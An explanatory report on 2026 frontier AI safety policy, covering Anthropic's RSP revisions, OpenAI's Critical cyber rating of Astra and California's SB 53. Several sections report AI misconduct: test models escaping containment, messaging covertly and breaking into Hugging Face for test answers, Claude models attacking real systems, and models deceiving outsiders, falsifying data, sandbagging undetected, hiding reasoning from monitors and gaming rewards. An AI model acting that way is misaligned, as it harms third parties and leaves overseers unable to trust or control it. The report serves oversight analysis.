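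### What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this language in *Version 3.0* (2026).

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows that even the first version of the policy, from 2023, had an escape clause. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to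 act.

Anthropic's earlier policy began with strong requirements that the company could lower if rivals did not match them. The new policy begins with weaker promises, and Anthropic will go further if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and separately what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The table summarises both lists as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update.

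| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could resist theft by states |
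| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish findings with outside review | Show that users, insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

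Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons by itself, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research on its own. It has therefore published a description of what it thinks safety requires and a smaller set of promises. This is unusually candid, but Anthropic could keep every promise even while the risk was higher than it considers acceptable.

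Two kinds of document are supposed to make up for the lost promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. The company must acknowledge significant absolute risk in these reports even if it adds little to that risk given rivals' models.

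Anthropic also stopped using a number to define catastrophe. In 2023 it set the minimum at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now refers to "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. These harms seem much larger than the old minimum, but without a figure it is hard to say by how much.

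The May 2026 rewording made the threshold for novel weapons look harder to meet, but it also loosened the threshold in one respect. In February the weapons had to threaten damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough.

### Why Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous

Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models reached a threshold, the company could add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to do the same. But it wrote that the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

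Biology is its main example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, but those results don't establish whether the models are dangerous. A large laboratory trial that it supported also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

A company can add a filter because "we cannot rule it out", but it is much harder to persuade a competitor to delay a product, or a government to pass a law, on the same evidence. Anthropic adds that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the safeguards it had in mind for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cites a RAND report that calls RAND's highest security level "currently not possible".

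This explanation is plausible, but ambiguity alone does not justify weaker promises. A company unsure whether a model is dangerous could instead choose a longer delay. Competition makes that delay seem like too great a disadvantage, and Anthropic explicitly attributes the change to a "collective action problem".

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Appendix A of the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would respond to what its rivals do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

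| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
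| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of this requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, because one promise depends on having a lead, which a single close rival removes, and the other depends on everyone being careful. Yet the race model predicts the most danger in this situation.

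In April, Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well. If it judges the risk from the industry to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it requires itself to explain how it compares with them, how much the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

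OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival in question. Anthropic does not, but it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections as a minimum whatever rivals do.

The promises also depend on how Anthropic defines automated research. In February, a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, either a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress had to double in speed, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely. Anthropic says the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors kept overall progress steady. Anthropic chose this definition because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, but the choice also postpones the date on which the two strongest promises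 about competitors could apply.

### Meta's current framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* removes much of the problem with its 2025 rule, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model now reaches High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any of the attack scenarios Meta has described. Two rival models could both do that, so the existence of one would not exempt the other. "Uniquely" remains in only one of the two routes to Critical.

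Meta says it will deploy a High or Critical model only if safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate or lower", a level at which the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. This standard does not depend on what rivals release. Meta compares each model with similar ones from other companies, but mainly to anticipate its risks and choose tests.

For Critical models, Meta promises to prevent theft of the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A safeguard that would put Meta too far behind its competitors might not count as commercially practicable.

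### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer assessing how much danger a model adds has to choose what to compare it with. The comparison can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, or a moving baseline that includes whatever anyone has released since.

| Rule | Baseline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold for biology | Fixed: tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Fixed: the best AI models of 2023 |
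| Meta's test for a "net new" danger | Nearly fixed: existing tools, but without general-purpose AI |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Moving: the world after a rival's release |
| Anthropic's analysis of marginal risk | Moving: the risks that other AI systems already pose |

The companies mostly use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous and moving ones to decide which safeguards to apply. A rival's release can therefore reduce a model's safeguards without changing its danger rating.

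A moving baseline can fail because small permitted increases compound. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people is 0.1 percent, and every developer follows a rule that a release may raise the existing risk by no more than 10 percent. The first release raises the risk to 0.11 percent, which becomes the baseline for the next. Four companies with three releases a year each would produce 24 releases in two years. If each release raised the risk by the full 10 percent, it would reach 0.1 × 1.1²⁴, or about 1 percent.

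| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.01 points |
| 8 | 0.21% | 0.02 points |
| 16 | 0.46% | 0.04 points |
| 24 | 0.98% | 0.09 points |

Every release passes, although together they make an attack almost ten times as likely. The last one adds about nine times as much risk as the first was allowed to add. If the developers kept the original 0.1 percent as their baseline and counted everyone's releases, the second release would fail, because it would bring the total to 0.121 percent.

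Fixed baselines have a different weakness, which is that they ignore what rivals have already released. If a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, an attacker can use that one, and a company that withholds its own product for years loses money without protecting anyone. A moving baseline is the right way to find out whether one company's restraint would still help, but a bad way to decide how much total risk is acceptable. No single company can enforce a limit on total risk, but a regulator could by setting one and dividing it between developers.

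### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument holds only if the rivals keep going, the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it, and its work at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its own models increase it.

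In the race model, everyone is safer when a team drops out. With enmity at 1, *μ* at 2 and no information, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 percent. But the model treats all teams alike, and Anthropic argues that they differ.

Suppose instead that one of the five teams is careful and has only a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, against 60 percent for each of the others. If each team is equally likely to win, the overall chance of disaster is 52 percent. That assumption is generous to the careful team, because caution slows a team down. If the careful team quits and the others carry on as before, the chance rises to 60 percent and the pause was a mistake. If the others race less hard and their risk falls to 50 percent, the model's figure for four teams, the pause helped slightly. The argument depends heavily on how rivals would respond,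 which nobody knows.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple model from Joe Carlsmith to argue against racing. In the model, a developer is safe as long as its "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, stays above the level it has reached. When capability is about to exceed that range, the developer has to hold back, and a race makes that harder. A race also leaves less time at each level to use the AI systems of the day for safety research. This weakens the claim that staying ahead is good for safety, since a leading company may do more research but have less time to use the results.

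Governments could reason the same way as companies. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's change but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. But they point out that a pause would have sent a strong signal to the public and to governments, and a report that admits unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

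They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill in Congress, but safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The argument against pausing unilaterally is strongest for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but any company can believe that about itself, and if all of them do, none will stop. By pausing training in August 2026, around the time it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI showed that a leading developer can stop.

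### What insiders said in 2026

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

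David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). This raises the same difficulty as one company pausing alone. If the most careful people leave, less careful people may make the decisions, but staying may lend credibility to a company they cannot change. Unlike a company that pauses, an employee who leaves can speak more freely and work for a regulator or an outside tester.

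Employees who had not resigned were also worried. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that many staff at both companies doubted their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back.

Employees who resign know things that outsiders do not, and giving up a well-paid job lends them some credibility. But they are also the employees who disagree most, so their views may not be typical. Robinson's complaint is especially relevant because Robinson worked on the kind of report in which OpenAI announces and defends its ratings. Even so, a broken culture could have produced either bad ratings or good ones reached in an unpleasant way.

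### Did competition change any verdict?

Good evidence shows that competitive pressure exists. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned for it in writing, and an employee at either company would almost certainly notice it. The evidence that this pressure changed the rules is equally good, because Anthropic said it did when withdrawing its promise.

It is much harder to show that competitive pressure led a company to judge a model to be below a threshold when, without competitors, it would have judged the same evidence differently. The best evidence of a motive comes from the defence of Anthropic's new policy. Williams and Freund report that one justification for the change was that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is an admission about incentives, but it does not identify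 a model that Anthropic rated too low.

The timing of some changes is suspicious. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and found in September that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it. xAI dropped hacking thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded. But Anthropic's outside reviewers also thought Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold, and xAI has not explained its reasons, so neither case establishes whether the company changed its thresholds to suit its model.

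OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence that competition does not always decide how a company classifies its models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, rather than finding a reason to call it High, even though Critical required stronger safeguards. Constantin puts the extra computation for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Still, flaws in software are relatively easy to confirm, so OpenAI may have had less room for interpretation than it would have had in biology.

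A convincing test would have an outside panel rate a model from the same unedited results the company used, without knowing which company built it or how close its rivals were. If companies regularly rated their models less dangerous than the panel did, and the gap grew when a competitor was about to launch, competitive pressure would be the likely explanation. Anthropic's Risk Reports could supply more direct evidence, because the company has promised that whenever it relies on comparisons with rivals to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, it will disclose how those comparisons affected its decision.

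## Models judged dangerous before release, August–December 2026

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and it told the public the next day. The company was already dealing with a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, by other OpenAI models. Astra took no part in that attack, but the two events forced OpenAI to decide how to handle a model that is dangerous even when only its own staff use it.

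### OpenAI's warning about Astra

To reach Critical for cybersecurity, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI disclosed very little evidence on 7 August. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and the opinions of experts, but gave no scores and did not name the tests. It announced several changes:

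- stricter security for Astra and similar models, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights
- a pause in any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standards
- automated monitoring of Astra's reasoning wherever the model acts as an agent, including in training
- tests of Astra's abilities with government agencies and outside safety organisations

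According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

### What OpenAI paused

On 18 August OpenAI described a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

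The finding about Astra probably did not cause the two-week pause. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the pause began. But OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have started by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. On 1 September OpenAI said the pause had followed the Hugging Face attack. The finding about Astra led more clearly to the narrower pause of 7 August, which covered work that fell short of the new security standards.

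OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls, despite its rule on halting development of Critical models. This may satisfy the rule if the controls counted as adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not explain in its announcements how it had applied the rule.

The company restarted the large run on 28 August after pausing it for at least ten days. It said that new safety and security requirements were in place and that the overall setback to its research was great.

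### The evidence for the Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, having previously said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, contains most of the evidence.

Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

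The most relevant tests used real, widely deployed software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Working with up to 64 copies of itself, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

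An outside company, Irregular, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

These results don't fully fit the definition of Critical, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular reports none. Their results may differ because they used different standards for "hardened", or because OpenAI gave Astra more time and computing power. OpenAI worded its verdict as a finding, but it seems to have chosen the more cautious rating where the evidence left doubt.

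Astra did not reach Critical in biology, scoring below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four current tests for that level. It came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a gene-carrying virus would assemble properly, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. In AI self-improvement, it solved 78 percent of a set of real research bugs, below OpenAI's threshold for High.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

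OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after its Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient and its leaders agreed. They considered three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Either a malicious user or the model itself could start such an attack.

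OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. Without any other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters and restricted access to the most dangerous abilities. In its ordinary form, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a sample attack to prove a flaw is real. With the settings for vetted defenders, which OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue, it completed 92 percent.

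The second route, in which the model acts without permission, depends on Astra's own behaviour. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting but off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack that target in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a similar simulation. When the instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet, it took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. For example, it wrote harmful code for other people's projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often wrote that it might be in a simulation, so nobody knows how it would behave in a real setting. OpenAI later added to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish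 that the model is reliable.

Other outside testers also examined Astra before its release:

- SecureBio recorded its highest score yet on a test of virology troubleshooting, 57.8 percent, but found Astra no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two other biology tests.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra wrote about being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, and Apollo concluded that its good behaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment.
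- Four private companies searched for jailbreaks, with feedback on which safeguards had stopped them. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

One safeguard became weaker. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, Astra could do so undetected. The monitors also run while the model works, so harm can occur before they intervene. OpenAI judged that Astra's better alignment outweighed these problems, but gave no estimate of the remaining risk.

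### The US government's part

The US government examined Astra but did not approve it. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a June 2026 order that created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for giving the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the order expressly authorises no compulsory licence or clearance.

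Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The White House does not plan to publish the rules it follows. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that officials had asked for no changes to Astra. This offers little reassurance because the public does not know what the officials tested or what result would have worried them.

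The government had acted more forcefully in June. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request to limit GPT-5.6 the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI itself chose to delay Astra, then informed the administration.

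### How Anthropic released its Mythos models

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Both companies gave trusted users the most dangerous abilities first, but they divided access differently.

| Model | First or fullest access | Wider access | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners | Anthropic withheld it from the public | Safety concerns |
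| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Partners received Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards | The public received Fable 5 with them | Partners need fewer restrictions for defensive work |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Businesses in OpenAI's Daybreak programme; a small group of testers for advanced hacking work | Paying ChatGPT users, with added safeguards | Defenders should find flaws before attackers do |

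Anthropic's restriction kept Mythos-level ability scarce only briefly. By 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos. In September, Anthropic repeated the two-part release with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

OpenAI restricted Astra based on a published threshold, so outsiders can compare the model's results with the definition and argue about the rating. Anthropic's policy has no separate entry for cyberattacks, so its decision to withhold Mythos Preview is harder to check, though it may have been just as careful.

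The companies also differed over pausing, though less in practice than in their public positions. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring, after finding that models could cheat on some of them. In February it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training for a similar reason.

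### The Hugging Face attack

The main attacker in the July breach of Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking tasks in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped, exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorised, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August.

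Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The OpenAI models also used four accounts on other companies' services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI blamed both the models and its own safeguards. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI had therefore given persistent models tasks that might have been impossible and no good way to stop. The monitors it used on many other internal systems were not running on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

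The models' behaviour was also at fault. Their written reasoning shows that some copies recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued, while others refused to take part. Training had rewarded the main model for cheating in increasingly complex ways. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot".

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the security alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, without knowing who was responsible. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack on the same day that OpenAI released its technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how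 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left the connection open.

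| Model | What happened | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The most concerning case; it disregarded strong evidence that its targets were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Reckless; it recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it |
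| Internal research model | It broke into unrelated systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real | It misread the evidence, and its decision to stop may have been luck |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Preliminary: no more severe than the others |

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models' reasoning described the internet as part of a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic decided that this reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the models to continue, and regretted relying on what the models said they believed. The later explanation is more convincing because it comes from experiments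 and is less flattering to the company. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases.

Other developers and testers had similar problems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta said that one of its models had hacked an outside system, which it blamed on an error by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

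### A dangerous model or a dangerous test?

As Anthropic says, the four Anthropic cases would not have happened if the test environment had been closed. But models differ greatly in what they do when a test set-up fails. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The test was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models.

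When Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 stronger hints that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 is therefore the clearest case of a dangerous model among the four.

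The Hugging Face attack provides stronger evidence of dangerous ability, because OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to contain them. But the danger also depended heavily on the test set-up. OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when it gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

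None of these incidents came near a threshold for catastrophe. One of the lowest thresholds, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Nobody reported a death. The Mythos 5 package would have had to cause an average loss of about $67 million on each of the 15 affected systems to reach $1 billion. In July, Anthropic described the loss of several hundred rows of company data to Opus 4.7 as the most serious effect it had found.

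The incidents are better evidence of how likely a catastrophe is than of how large it would be. They are near misses that might warn of a much larger disaster, and they show that a model can attack outsiders even though no user wants it to. The models' goals were also narrow. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued any goal beyond solving the exercise or tried to hide what they had done, so the incidents are much weaker evidence that a model will deliberately seize power.

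### Why keeping a model internal is not enough

These incidents showed that a model can be dangerous to outsiders before its release. OpenAI's framework had partly reflected the view that this danger begins at release, since it reserved strong safeguards during development for Critical models. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the models attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

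A model can be less protected before release than after it. Developers remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability, set it extremely hard problems, and sometimes have an outside company run the tests. Customers usually get the same model with filters, monitoring and clearer limits. Internal use is still safer in other ways, because the developer knows who has access and can shut the model down. OpenAI, for example, deactivated and encrypted the research model after the Hugging Face attack.

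OpenAI now monitors all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. New versions of Astra must pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use them, and at first only a limited group has access. Anthropic added a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and asked its outside testers to check that each environment is sealed.

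These measures depend heavily on monitors that models may learn to mislead. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

### Models that may never be released

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

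The sources gave two main reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people watching. The second claim goes further than OpenAI's published results for Astra, which mostly concern what the model can hide when told to.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied having such models. But the sources were anonymous, and the article contains no test results or ratings, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these models has crossed a threshold.

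In September, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judged current models low-risk. He also warned that month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These views are consistent with each other and with the article if the danger comes mainly from the next models. The low-risk judgement may not apply to models Anthropic has built since.

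Another response is to prepare for dangerous models wherever they come from. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The summer's incidents partly support this view. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, largely with its own AI tools, while two organisations that Claude had broken into did not notice until Anthropic contacted them. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon, so its own restraint can protect potential victims only for a while.

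Resilience is a less complete answer to the worries of the employees who spoke to Mills. Better defences at hospitals and banks would limit the damage if a model escaped, but they would not help a developer tell whether a model is deceiving it during testing.

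## Legal definitions of catastrophe, 2024–2026

On 29 September 2025, California became the first US state to enact a law specifically about the safety of the most advanced AI models. Under that law, SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures determine what developers have to plan for and disclose. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that had much the same figures but used them to limit when the government could stop a model.

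### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first passed a bill on the subject, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill defined several kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that commits what would be a crime, with limited human oversight
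- other harms of comparable gravity

It gave no number for "mass casualties".

*SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would also have had to write safety protocols before they began training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits. *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, adds that fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

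Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then set up a working group, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 followed its recommendations. The new bill had no ban, no mandatory shutdown switch and, in its final form, no mandatory audits.

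*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies choose their own precautions but must disclose the evidence behind them, and officials can check some of what the companies say.

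### SB 53's test, element by element

The law applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A risk must satisfy all six elements of the definition to count as catastrophic. The table follows the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), and adds a plain reading of the terms the definition leaves open.

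| Element | What satisfies it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | A danger that a developer could anticipate and that is big enough to matter | A far-fetched danger |
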